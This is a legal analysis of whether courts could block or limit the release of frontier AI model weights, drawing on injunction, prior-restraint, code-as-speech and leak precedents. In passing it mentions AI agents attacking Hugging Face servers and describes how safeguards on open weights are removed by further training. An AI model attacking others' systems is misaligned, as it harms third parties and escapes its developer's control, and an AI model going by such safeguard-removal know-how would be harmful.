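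A remark in *Winter* might help challengers. The Court found it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar for 40 years, so the training was not "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment". A first release of frontier model weights fits that description much better. But the remark was about the National Environmental Policy Act, which applies to federal agencies and not to private companies.

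### Bacteria on potatoes, alfalfa in the fields

The same Act did stop the release of an engineered organism. In 1984 scientists at the University of California, Berkeley planned to apply genetically altered bacteria to a row of potatoes to reduce frost damage. *Frost Inhibiting Bacteria* notes that this would have been the first deliberate release of such bacteria, after technical problems had ended two earlier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had approved the experiment, which was due to begin around 25 May. The Foundation on Economic Trends, a campaign group, sued and asked the judge to stop both this experiment and every other such release that NIH had approved (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, 1984).

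The trial judge did both. In February 1985 the D.C. Circuit agreed that NIH had not properly considered whether it needed to write an environmental impact statement, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The appeals court kept the potato experiment on hold until NIH had done an adequate assessment, but it lifted the general ban on approvals. The university's lawyer hoped to go ahead that spring, but the scientists did not treat their potatoes until 1987.

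NIH had skipped a step that the law required, and that was enough to delay the irreversible release of the bacteria, even though no judge found that they were dangerous.

*Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) made such orders harder to get. The Department of Agriculture had deregulated a type of alfalfa, engineered to survive the weedkiller Roundup, without preparing an impact statement. Growers of ordinary alfalfa feared that bees would carry pollen from the engineered crop into their fields. A trial judge in San Francisco cancelled the deregulation and banned almost all new planting across the country until the department finished the statement. He let farmers who had already planted the crop keep growing it, with precautions.

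The Supreme Court struck down the planting ban by seven votes to one. A plaintiff who proves a violation of the Act must still satisfy the same four-part test as in *eBay* to get an injunction. The ban was also unnecessary, because cancelling the deregulation had already made new planting illegal and nobody had appealed that part of the decision. The department completed its study and deregulated the crop again in January 2011.

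In both disputes the release depended on a federal approval that a court could suspend or cancel. A company that wants to publish weights generally needs no approval, so the plaintiff has to ask for an injunction, the remedy that the Supreme Court considered excessive in *Monsanto*. In both cases the higher court also rejected the broadest part of the trial judge's order, so a request to block one named model will have a better chance than a request for an industry-wide freeze.

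### What evidence a judge would have

Preliminary injunction hearings are less formal than trials, and judges can rely on sworn statements, including material they would have to exclude at trial. In an AI case, the first document offered as evidence is likely to be the system card, the developer's report on what its model can do and which risks it tested. The developer would find it hard to dispute its own findings.

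Developers usually publish the card on the day of the release, so a plaintiff who sues earlier has to ask the judge to order the company to hand over its test results quickly.

The tests may also be the wrong ones. Results for a hosted model with its safeguards working are weak evidence of what strangers could do with the weights. A better test removes the safeguards and trains the model to do harm. OpenAI did this before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reported that the altered models still fell short of the company's "High" level of danger in biology and hacking. The plaintiff's experts would want to know whether a determined attacker could have done better with more time and money.

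Federal judges have to check that expert testimony is reliable before they use it. They ask whether anyone can test the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it and whether the field generally accepts it. Johnson thought these questions were useless in the collider case, because testing the plaintiffs' theory meant risking the destruction of the Earth and nearly every physicist had a stake in the outcome. AI experts often have a stake too, through employment, shares or public campaigning, but much of their evidence can be tested. For example, an expert can measure how often a model finds a working way into a computer system, and the other side can repeat the measurement. The judge will have to depend on opinion about how many people will misuse published model weights, because nobody can measure that in the same way.

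### Who pays if the order was a mistake

Rule 65 requires federal judges to set security at an amount they consider proper. A defendant in federal court generally cannot recover more than the bond for a mistaken injunction. If a delay cost the developer $200 million, a $10,000 bond would leave it with almost all of the loss.

Judges often set low bonds for public-interest groups, but they don't have to. In 2010 an opinion by Judge Posner upheld a $10,000 bond required of an environmental group in a logging dispute and rejected its argument that nonprofits should be exempt. California state courts require security from private plaintiffs, which is an obstacle for the San Francisco nonprofits, but the state's attorney general is exempt. In Florida, a judge may excuse the state from posting a bond.

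The bond also affects Posner's formula, which counts only irreparable harm. Few charities could post a bond large enough to cover the developer's whole loss, but a rich competitor might. If one did, Hd would fall to nearly zero, and even the hosted model in the invented example would be off the market until trial.

### Would anyone know what "more capable" means?

Rule 65 requires the order to describe the forbidden act without referring to the complaint or another document. Florida has a very similar rule, and California's courts also require clarity. In *Schmidt v. Lessard* (1974), the Supreme Court threw out an order that told Wisconsin officials not to enforce "the present Wisconsin scheme" for committing people to mental hospitals, because the order was too vague to obey.

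The nonprofits' proposed limit, nothing more capable than the developers' best systems of 12 November 2026, is clear enough in ordinary conversation. As an order it has several problems:

- A company may have a stronger model in internal use than the one it sells, and the order would have to say which is the baseline.
- A new model can be better at programming and worse at translation. The phrase does not say which ability counts.
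- Scores change with the tools a model can use and the time it has to work. The same weights could be on either side of the line.
- A developer cannot measure a model until it has at least partly trained it. If the order forbids development, the company might be in contempt before it could know.

A judge could replace the phrase with a fixed list of tests and state the scores and conditions in the order. That would be clear, but a company could train a model to score just below the limit, and the list might miss the dangerous ability. A limit on computing power would be easier to check, but it would cover large harmless models and miss a small model that better methods had made dangerous.

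An order not to publish the weights of one named model avoids most of these difficulties. But the order would need to cover altered copies too, or the developer could retrain the model slightly and publish the result under another name. It would also need to define "altered", since a developer can train a new model on an old one's answers without copying any of its weights.

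## Does free speech protect the publication of weights?

An order not to publish a named model's weights is easier to draft than a freeze on AI development, but it looks more like censorship. The First Amendment restricts orders that stop people from speaking or publishing. If the First Amendment covers weights, a plaintiff who meets the ordinary test for an injunction may still lose.

### Forbidding publication in advance

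A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts generally prefer to let people speak and deal with any harm afterwards.

The leading case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down, 5–4, a state law that let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. A judge had used the law to close a Minneapolis weekly that had accused officials of protecting gangsters. Anyone the paper had libelled could still sue for damages after publication. The Court left room for exceptional cases, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

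That exception matters here because damages can partly compensate for a ruined reputation, but they cannot reverse the sinking of a ship or recall weights that have been published.

The Court set a very high bar for using the exception in *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case. The government wanted to stop two newspapers from printing a classified history of the Vietnam War, and it lost 6–3, 15 days after a judge first restrained the *Times*. All nine justices wrote opinions. In its short joint ruling, the Court held little more than that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints. Lawyers usually take the test from Justice Potter Stewart, who asked whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, use the same three adjectives for what they call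 a classic prior restraint, which includes a judge's order against publishing.

A plaintiff could fairly easily show that harm from publishing the weights would be irreparable. It would be harder to show that the harm would be "direct" and "immediate", because it would come through other people's use of the model, perhaps months later.

Private plaintiffs face the same presumption as the government. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), the Supreme Court threw out an injunction that a real-estate broker had won against a neighbourhood group's leaflets. The nonprofits in San Francisco therefore can't avoid the presumption on the ground that they are private.

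### The hydrogen-bomb article

The closest precedent for stopping a dangerous technical publication is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had worked out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to publish his account to show that official secrecy was stifling debate. Its editors sent the Department of Energy a copy to check for accuracy.

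Officials replied that about a fifth of the text was secret and offered to rewrite it. The magazine refused, so the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it and authorises injunctions to keep it secret. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March 1979 and a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

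Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb would still take a large industrial effort. But he found that it could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they were historical and no statute had allowed the government to suppress them by injunction. He thought the article's technical details were more like troop movements in wartime, and that the public could debate nuclear policy without them.

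He then compared the two possible mistakes. If he wrongly stopped the magazine, he would seriously infringe its rights. If he wrongly let it publish, he might help bring about a nuclear war, and the people killed could no longer exercise a right to publish. Judge Posner turned a similar comparison into a formula seven years later, and both have the same weakness when the possible loss is enormous. Warren did not quantify the chance that this article would lead to a war.

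The injunction lasted less than six months. While the magazine's appeal was pending, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, put much of the same information in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The government got an order against a student paper in Berkeley, but on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter. The government abandoned its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No appeals court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so it carries little authority.

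The secret got out partly because several people could work it out independently. Nobody can reconstruct a frontier model's weights from library research, so an order against the one company that holds the file could last longer, unless someone steals the file or a competitor publishes an equally capable model. On the other hand, a reader of Morland's article still needed a weapons industry to build a bomb, while someone who downloads weights needs only enough computers to run them.

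### How software became speech

Programmers write source code in a language that people can read. A computer translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the computer runs. Three federal appeals courts decided around 2000 how far the First Amendment covers both kinds of code.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a government licence first. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him, two to one. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, explains that the court compared cryptographers' source code to economists' graphs. The court held that the code was speech and that the licence requirement was an invalid prior restraint, because officials had too much discretion and the rules lacked procedural safeguards. It deliberately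 did not rule on object code. The full Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the ruling, but never did so. Lawyers still cite *Bernstein*, but courts do not have to follow it.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged the same export rules. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it applied only intermediate scrutiny, which is much easier for the government to satisfy than the test for a prior restraint. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and a restriction that doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

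*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) was about a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit also used intermediate scrutiny and upheld a permanent injunction against posting the program, because the law targeted what the code did, not the information it conveyed. California's Supreme Court took a similar view of the same program in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), where the plaintiff said the code contained a stolen trade secret. The court held that a preliminary injunction is not a prior restraint if it does not target the content of speech. The San Francisco judge must follow *Bunner*, so it is more useful to the nonprofits than *Progressive*, although their case involves no stolen secret.

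### The Third Circuit's test

The most recent appeals ruling concerns files for 3D-printing guns. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who isn't a registered or licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes them, has been in court over them for years. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the company's challenge to the New Jersey law, in an opinion by Judge Cheryl Krause (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026)).

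The court rejected the slogan that code is speech. *Junger* had compared source code to a musical score, which few people can read but musicians use to communicate. Krause answered that a score can't make anything happen merely because someone wrote it, while code can. Robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach bank robbery, she noted, but the First Amendment doesn't protect it. Code with no expressive use or purpose falls outside the First Amendment altogether. To decide whether particular code is covered, a judge has to look at:

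- its technical nature, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating with whom, including whether the recipient is a person or a machine;
- what the code is for;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

Defense Distributed lost because it didn't include enough detail about any of this in its complaint. It listed file types and claimed that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add details.

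Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, while *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes it as a new obstacle. The ruling both helps and hinders publishers, since it accepts that code can be speech but requires the publisher to prove that its code is.

Publishers are already adjusting to the ruling. Two weeks after it, a federal judge in Florida used the five factors to refuse emergency relief to the operator of another gun-file website, according to Blackman and Flores (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*. The operator and his fellow plaintiffs have since described his files as digital sculptures full of parody, including a gun named to mock Pennsylvania's governor, as AmmoLand's *CTRLPEW Expands Federal Lawsuit, Accuses California Of Policing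 3D Gun Speech* (2026) reports. An AI developer could plead its case as carefully, but a humorous file name will not persuade many judges that the file is mainly parody.

Blackman and Flores, who represent Defense Distributed, have asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling. They argue that code which communicates with people is speech even if it also performs a function, and that judges should consider that function later, when deciding whether the restriction is justified. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows no decision yet. Even if the company wins, judges would still have to decide whether weights communicate with people.

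### Are weights speech?

No appeals court has ruled on whether free speech protects the publication of weights. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks weights usually aren't speech because they mainly serve as instructions to a machine. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code for a small model, but even an expert can't read meaning from a list of billions of numbers. Mark and Scher agree, but they think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. In *Securing the Weights* (2026), Trevino and Nikolich conclude that distributing weights is conduct, not speech.

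These writers often compare weights to object code, but weights may have a weaker claim to protection, because object code at least begins with something a programmer wrote. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) makes this distinction about copyright and takes no position on free speech. If weights are like object code, the case law is less favourable to plaintiffs than it first appears. *Bernstein* did not decide whether object code is protected, and Krause's opinion notes that *Corley* presumed it was protected when one programmer uses it to communicate with another.

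Developers have a decent argument that weights can communicate in that way. Microsoft (2026), in a letter supporting open models, points out that anyone can inspect them, and researchers do. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied the internals of a small network that had learned a form of clock arithmetic, and worked out that it was using trigonometry. They learned an idea from the weights, but it took specialised analysis, and nobody can yet do the same for a whole frontier model.

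A developer can also argue that weights are scientific data, which researchers routinely publish without expecting anyone to read every number. Rozenshtein replies that people mainly use weights to run the model, not as a description of something else. That seems right for most downloads. A judge could still protect the minority of uses that involve research, especially if a ban would stop scientists from sharing models they study.

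Some writers want broader protection. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits how far the government can regulate the publication and use of open models. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, would require the government to show that such regulations are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies exercise editorial judgment when they select and arrange posts. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, is looking for the facts that would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression. That is probably the right approach for supporters, since Defense Distributed lost for lack of facts.

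Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, in which case the First Amendment would apply but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. A ban might also violate users' rights by stopping them from using a model to speak or receive information, much as a ban on selling video games would violate players' rights whether or not the games' object code is itself protected speech. He thinks the second argument rarely helps, because most people use models through a company's servers and don't need the weights.

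The type of danger may matter more than whether the weights count as speech. In an earlier case, the Second Circuit held that software was not speech when it was meant to make users act automatically, without using their judgment. A model that breaks into computers by itself causes harm through what it does, so an order against releasing it should face intermediate scrutiny at most. If a model instead explains how to grow a dangerous virus, the harm occurs because a person reads the explanation and acts on it. The developer could then argue that the order targets the content of speech, as the order against *The Progressive* did, and demand the strictest test. A plaintiff with evidence of both dangers would therefore do better to lead with the hacking evidence.

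### What the model says

People read a chatbot's answers, unlike a model's weights, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) raised the question of whether those answers are speech. A Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots, killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of them and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, however. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

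Conway wrote that the company had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls that contrary to law and logic. The criticism is stronger when it is based on the listener's rights. Mark and Scher note that the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, even though its authors had no First Amendment rights. Mark and Scher expect judges to protect text that a person uses a model to write, but not to give the model speech rights.

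Trevino and Nikolich use the same idea to separate outputs from weights, because users listen to outputs but not to weights. A developer could answer that a right to hear the output means little if the government can ban the file that produces it. That argument is strongest when the user can't use a hosted version, for instance because she needs to keep medical records on her own computers.

### Hosting, internal use and training

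A company that runs a hosted service has a stronger speech claim than one that only publishes weights, because an order to shut the service down would stop its users from asking questions and getting answers. The strength of the claim also depends on the order. Florida wants to stop ChatGPT from using first-person language, and a rule about words is an obvious target for a First Amendment defence. Florida's demand for a warning at each login is easier to defend, since courts often allow the government to require a short factual warning about a product. Age checks fall in between, because minors have speech rights too.

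Internal deployment has no public audience. Employees who use a model to write have some First Amendment claim, but an agent that attacks another company's servers is sending commands to machines, and under *Corley* such commands are never protected. OpenAI would struggle to describe the Hugging Face attack as expression. An order on how companies contain their agents therefore raises few First Amendment problems.

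Training is further from speech than running a chatbot, but developers can argue that it is a step towards speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. A developer might say that a limit on the computing power used to train language models is the same kind of burden. The plaintiff would answer that the limit exists because of what the finished system can do, and leaves engineers free to publish their code and research. An order that also suppressed the research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher think a government scheme to classify AI research would be a classic prior restraint.

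So the First Amendment is a smaller obstacle to Florida's ban on new models than to some of its requests about the existing chatbot.

### Why emergency orders are more vulnerable

Judges are most suspicious of an order that stops speech before a court has properly decided whether the law protects it. In *Carroll v. Princess Anne* (1968), a Maryland judge had barred a white supremacist group for ten days from holding rallies, without telling the group or hearing from it. The Supreme Court held that the judge should have tried to give notice first, and that an order restricting speech must be as narrow as possible. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice William Brennan objected even to the short restraints that lower courts had imposed while they considered the evidence, and the dissenters complained that the Court had decided too fast.

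An injunction after trial avoids much of this criticism. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped a Pittsburgh newspaper from sorting job advertisements by sex, partly because the order would not take effect until the courts had finally decided that the practice was unprotected. The order in *Corley* also came after a full trial. A judge who has heard experts on both sides can make findings on each of the Third Circuit's five factors, while a judge on the first day of a lawsuit may not know what the file does.

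In California, an emergency order on weak constitutional ground might not stop a developer from publishing weights. In federal court, a company that defied an injunction by publishing usually couldn't escape punishment by arguing that the order was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court applied that rule in 1967 to Martin Luther King Jr. and others who had marched in Birmingham, Alabama, despite a court order. California's courts do allow that defence. A developer there that was confident of its First Amendment argument could publish the weights and then fight a contempt charge, but no ruling at that point could undo the release.

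A plaintiff can make the restraint easier to defend by asking for a narrower order. The order could cover one model's weights for a fixed number of weeks while independent experts test the model. The developer could still say almost anything about the model, publish its research, source code and test results, and give outside scientists supervised access. If it is safe enough, the developer could also offer the model through its own servers, so that most users could still use it.

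The safest way to keep the file private until the hearing is a very short restraining order, with notice to the developer and a firm date for hearing evidence. Warren moved from a restraining order to a preliminary injunction in 17 days. A judge could match that pace in an AI case only if the developer handed over its test results almost immediately.

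## What can a court still do once files are public?

If the developer publishes the file before a court blocks the release, a judge can still limit the damage but cannot get the file back. How much a late order achieves depends mainly on how far the file has already spread.

### How weights spread

Most people download open models from Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July 2026, with a browser or a line of code. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, measured how quickly downloads of recent models added up after release:

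| Model | First 7 days | First 30 days | First 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (OpenAI) | 429,000 | 2.7 million | 10.3 million |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 362,000 | 4.4 million | 8.1 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 10.4 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25,000 | 114,000 | 648,000 |

OpenAI's model averaged about 2,500 downloads an hour in its first week and had reached 788,000 downloads after 14 days. Even Judge Lin's unusually quick ruling for Anthropic took 17 days. GLM-5.3, released on 4 September 2026, had about 410,000 downloads within a month, according to Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*.

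These figures count requests for the file, not people. Software that fetches the model every time it starts inflates the total, while a company that downloads it once and serves thousands of customers from its own copy counts once. But even if only one request in a hundred came from a new user, more than 4,000 people would have had GPT-OSS 120B within a week. The file is about 65 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap USB stick.

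Those users can pass it on through mirrors, which are other websites that keep complete copies. Some developers also publish on platforms such as Alibaba's ModelScope. With peer-to-peer software such as BitTorrent, everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so a court has no central server to shut down.

People also change models and upload the results under new names. Some compress a model to run on an ordinary computer, and others train it for a new task or merge it with another model. *Darwin Family* (2026), a paper on a group of small models, reports about 33,000 downloads of the developer's own files and about 63,600 of versions that other people had repackaged. If the developer had deleted its files, about two-thirds of the downloads could have continued. These are the developer's own figures for a minor family, and larger families can have many more derived models.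 Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for its Qwen family, according to Business Standard. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (2026) that Hugging Face counted 151,448, but only on its own platform.

A host that wanted to remove every model derived from a particular one would have trouble finding them all. Hugging Face has a label for the model that another is based on, but uploaders fill it in themselves and can leave it blank. To trace these connections, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) had to combine automatic searches with notes collected by hand.

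Deleting the original files stops new downloads from that address but doesn't affect copies people already have. Changing the licence doesn't help much either. Many developers use the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable by its own terms, so a stricter licence can apply only to later versions. Even if a developer could withdraw its permission, it would have to find and sue each person who ignored the change.

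A safer replacement has the same limitation, because anyone who wants to misuse the model can keep the old version and remove its safeguards with modest further training.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta's experience in 2023 shows that a takedown achieves little, even for a company that never meant to publish. On 24 February, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Users soon put copies on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and on Hugging Face. CyberScoop reported that several torrents were available and that someone had asked Meta to add a link to one on its GitHub page.

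Meta responded with copyright notices. American law protects a website from liability for its users' copyright infringement if, among other things, it promptly removes material when the owner complains, so hosts usually comply without a court order. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March, Meta asked GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl and said that most or all of other users' copies of it also infringed. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 projects, including the original. Vice reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights.

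One notice therefore removed 403 projects, more than most plaintiffs could expect, but it did not affect the torrents. In June two US senators complained to Meta that the model was available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight", according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

Neither Florida nor the San Francisco nonprofits could use this shortcut, because only the copyright owner or its agent can send such a notice. The developer could, but it has already given everyone permission to share the file if it published under an open licence. It is also unclear whether copyright covers weights at all, since a machine produces the numbers.

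### Defense Distributed and the files that stayed online

Before its dispute with New Jersey, the gun-file company Defense Distributed spent years in litigation with the federal government. That litigation is the closest precedent for a case about weights. The company began posting files for 3D-printed gun parts in 2012 and later added the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. On 8 May 2013 the State Department told it to take the files down, because posting them online might count as exporting weapons data without a licence. By then people had downloaded them hundreds of thousands of times. The company complied, but the files remained on The Pirate Bay, a torrent site.

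In 2015 the company sued and asked for a preliminary injunction that would let it publish while the case continued. The trial judge refused, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld that decision two to one in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). The majority reasoned that wrongly keeping the ban would violate the company's constitutional rights only temporarily, while wrongly lifting it would leave the new files online "essentially forever". A temporary order lifting the ban would therefore be permanent in practice.

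The company called this absurd, because its files were already on The Pirate Bay. The majority answered that the company also wanted to publish new files, including some for milling the part of an AR-15 rifle that federal law treats as the firearm, so most of the possible harm had not happened yet. A plaintiff trying to block the release of an AI model could make the same argument when earlier models in the series are already public.

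Judge Edith Jones dissented. She argued that losing free speech even briefly is irreparable and pointed out that the company had already been silent for more than three years. She also criticised the majority for not considering whether the company would probably win. Her first objection weakens the majority's comparison, because a publisher that wins after years of delay can then publish but can't get those years back. The two mistakes still differ, but that difference justifies a short delay much better than a long one. In 2017 the full court voted nine to five not to rehear the case (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2017)).

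The ruling is less helpful to someone suing an AI developer than it looks. The government's export rules already prohibited publication, and the court only declined to suspend them. An AI plaintiff would have to persuade a judge to impose a new prohibition. The majority also relied heavily on the government's view of national security.

In June 2018 the government changed its position and settled with the company, promising to exempt the files from the export rules and pay almost $40,000 towards its legal costs. On 27 July the exemption took effect and the company posted its files. A group of states led by Washington sued in Seattle on 30 July. Judge Robert Lasnik issued a temporary restraining order the next day, but by then the files had been public for four days.

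Lasnik replaced the order with a preliminary injunction in August. He rejected the argument that acting was pointless because copies were already online. He reasoned that posting a gun file on a well-known website could still do harm, even if a determined person might find the file in some remote part of the internet. His order still let the company send the files to people inside the United States, and the company began selling them to American customers the day after the ruling.

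The federal government later transferred control of these files to the Commerce Department. The states persuaded a second Seattle judge to block the transfer, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling, two to one, in April 2021, when the Liberator had been in circulation for eight years. The court held that Congress had exempted both departments' decisions from ordinary judicial review. The Commerce Department's exemption was the same export-control exemption that Legion faced over Fable 5. The court did not decide whether the files were dangerous.

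### Secrets that escape

In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*, the plaintiff sued too late despite having a strong reason to act. The DVD industry kept its copy-protection method secret until 6 October 1999, when DeCSS, the unlocking program also at issue in *Corley*, appeared on the internet. In November, industry lawyers sent 66 letters demanding that websites remove the program or links to it, and about 25 of the sites came down. The association sued Andrew Bunner and other website operators on 27 December. By then it had found the program, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries.

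Programmers responded to the lawsuit by spreading the code further. They held contests for the best way to distribute it, handed out disks at the courthouse and printed parts of it on T-shirts. In January 2000 the trial judge ordered the defendants not to post the code. He worried that if publication destroyed a trade secret, thieves would have a strong incentive to publish as quickly and widely as possible.

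The California Supreme Court held in 2003 that such an injunction could be constitutional if trade secret law justified it, and sent the case back. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) found that trade secret law did not justify it. There was no evidence that the method was still secret when Bunner posted it, and by the time the association sued, anyone interested could get the program, so an order against one more copy could not protect the secret. The court added that posting a secret online does not always destroy it, because if the posting is obscure or brief enough, the people who would use the information may never see it.

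The association had also failed to show that the copies it wanted removed would do "more or different harm" than the general release had already done. A court would probably ask a plaintiff suing over published weights for the same proof. The plaintiffs in *Corley* did not have that problem, because they relied on a copyright statute that did not require secrecy.

*Bank Julius Baer & Co. Ltd v. Wikileaks* (2008), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, shows the risk of orders that cover too much. A Swiss bank sued WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, over confidential client records. Like the San Francisco nonprofits, it relied partly on California's law against unfair business practices. WikiLeaks did not appear in court at first, so the bank made a deal with Dynadot, the company that had registered the site's name. Judge Jeffrey White approved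 the deal on 15 February, and Dynadot locked the address wikileaks.org. This cut off access through that address to the whole site, not only the bank's papers.

Two weeks later White cancelled the order. Mirror sites in several countries were carrying the documents, and publicity about the order had drawn more attention to them. White also doubted that the order was constitutional or that he had jurisdiction, because the bank was foreign and the owner of the site's domain name was an Australian living in Kenya. He suggested that, if any order was possible, it might require WikiLeaks to black out the clients' identifying details. The bank dropped its suit less than a week later, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Swiss bank drops suit against Wikileaks*. BetaNews' *Julius Baer drops suit against Wikileaks* (2008) reported that the bank's documents were still on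 the site.

White and Lasnik both knew that copies existed elsewhere, but they came to opposite conclusions. Lasnik's view seems better suited to model weights, at least in the first days after release. A trade secret loses its legal protection once the relevant people know it, but the danger from a model may keep growing as more people get hold of it. Removing the copy that is easiest to find could therefore still prevent some harm. This argument gets weaker as mirrors multiply, and it fails if a search engine finds a mirror as easily as the original.

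### What a judge can still order

Most obviously, a court can order the developer to delete its upload and to ask the main hosts to remove other copies. Casual users would have more trouble finding the model, and some software that fetches it automatically would stop working. The plaintiff should give the judge a list of addresses and altered versions, and update it as new ones appear. Experts would also have to explain how many potential misusers the order would stop.

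A ban on updates and support would stop the developer from improving the model, publishing tools for it or selling help to companies that use it. Businesses might move to another model, but the ban would have little effect on criminals, and other programmers could continue the work. The ban could be dangerous if it stopped the developer from fixing a security flaw, so a sensible order would allow fixes and warnings.

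An order barring the next release would do more. The next model's weights are still private, so the order can prevent an irreversible step, as an order before the first release could have. The plaintiff may also have better evidence by then, such as how quickly strangers removed the first model's safeguards, what they did with it, and whether the developer's predictions were right. If nobody misused the first model, the developer will rely on that. A judge would still need a reason to think the next release would break the law, because one bad release does not justify a ban on everything the company may publish later.

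Orders to preserve records are easy to justify and often urgent. A company that expects a lawsuit must already keep relevant evidence, but a judge can specify what that includes: test results, internal warnings, messages about the decision to publish, and download logs. The plaintiff can separately demand logs from hosts. Preservation orders can also affect people outside the lawsuit. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing the company wanted them as evidence. OpenAI objected on behalf of its users' privacy, and the obligation ended that September. A developer that only publishes weights has no comparable record of what people ask the model, so it has less evidence to preserve.

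The judge can also require the developer to warn users. A developer that asked for contact details before allowing downloads on Hugging Face can email those users, and it can post a notice on the model's page for the rest, but a person who used a torrent might never see either. The warning can explain a flaw, recommend extra protection or ask people to stop using the model, but users don't have to comply. A company that ignored the warning would have more trouble claiming later that it didn't know about the danger, which might persuade cautious businesses to act.

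A court can still award damages after publication. In *Bunner*, the Court of Appeal discussed an older case in which a company had used a rival's secrets in a storage system for the US Navy and later published them. Publication might free everyone else to copy the secrets, but the company that took them could still owe damages. Likewise, a developer whose model had already caused harm could not avoid damages by arguing that it no longer controlled the weights. The plaintiff would still have to link its loss to that model and that developer. For a public nuisance, a state may also ask for money to reduce the danger, as the California cities did over lead paint. For published weights, such a fund might pay to repair vulnerable computer systems, but no court has approved one.

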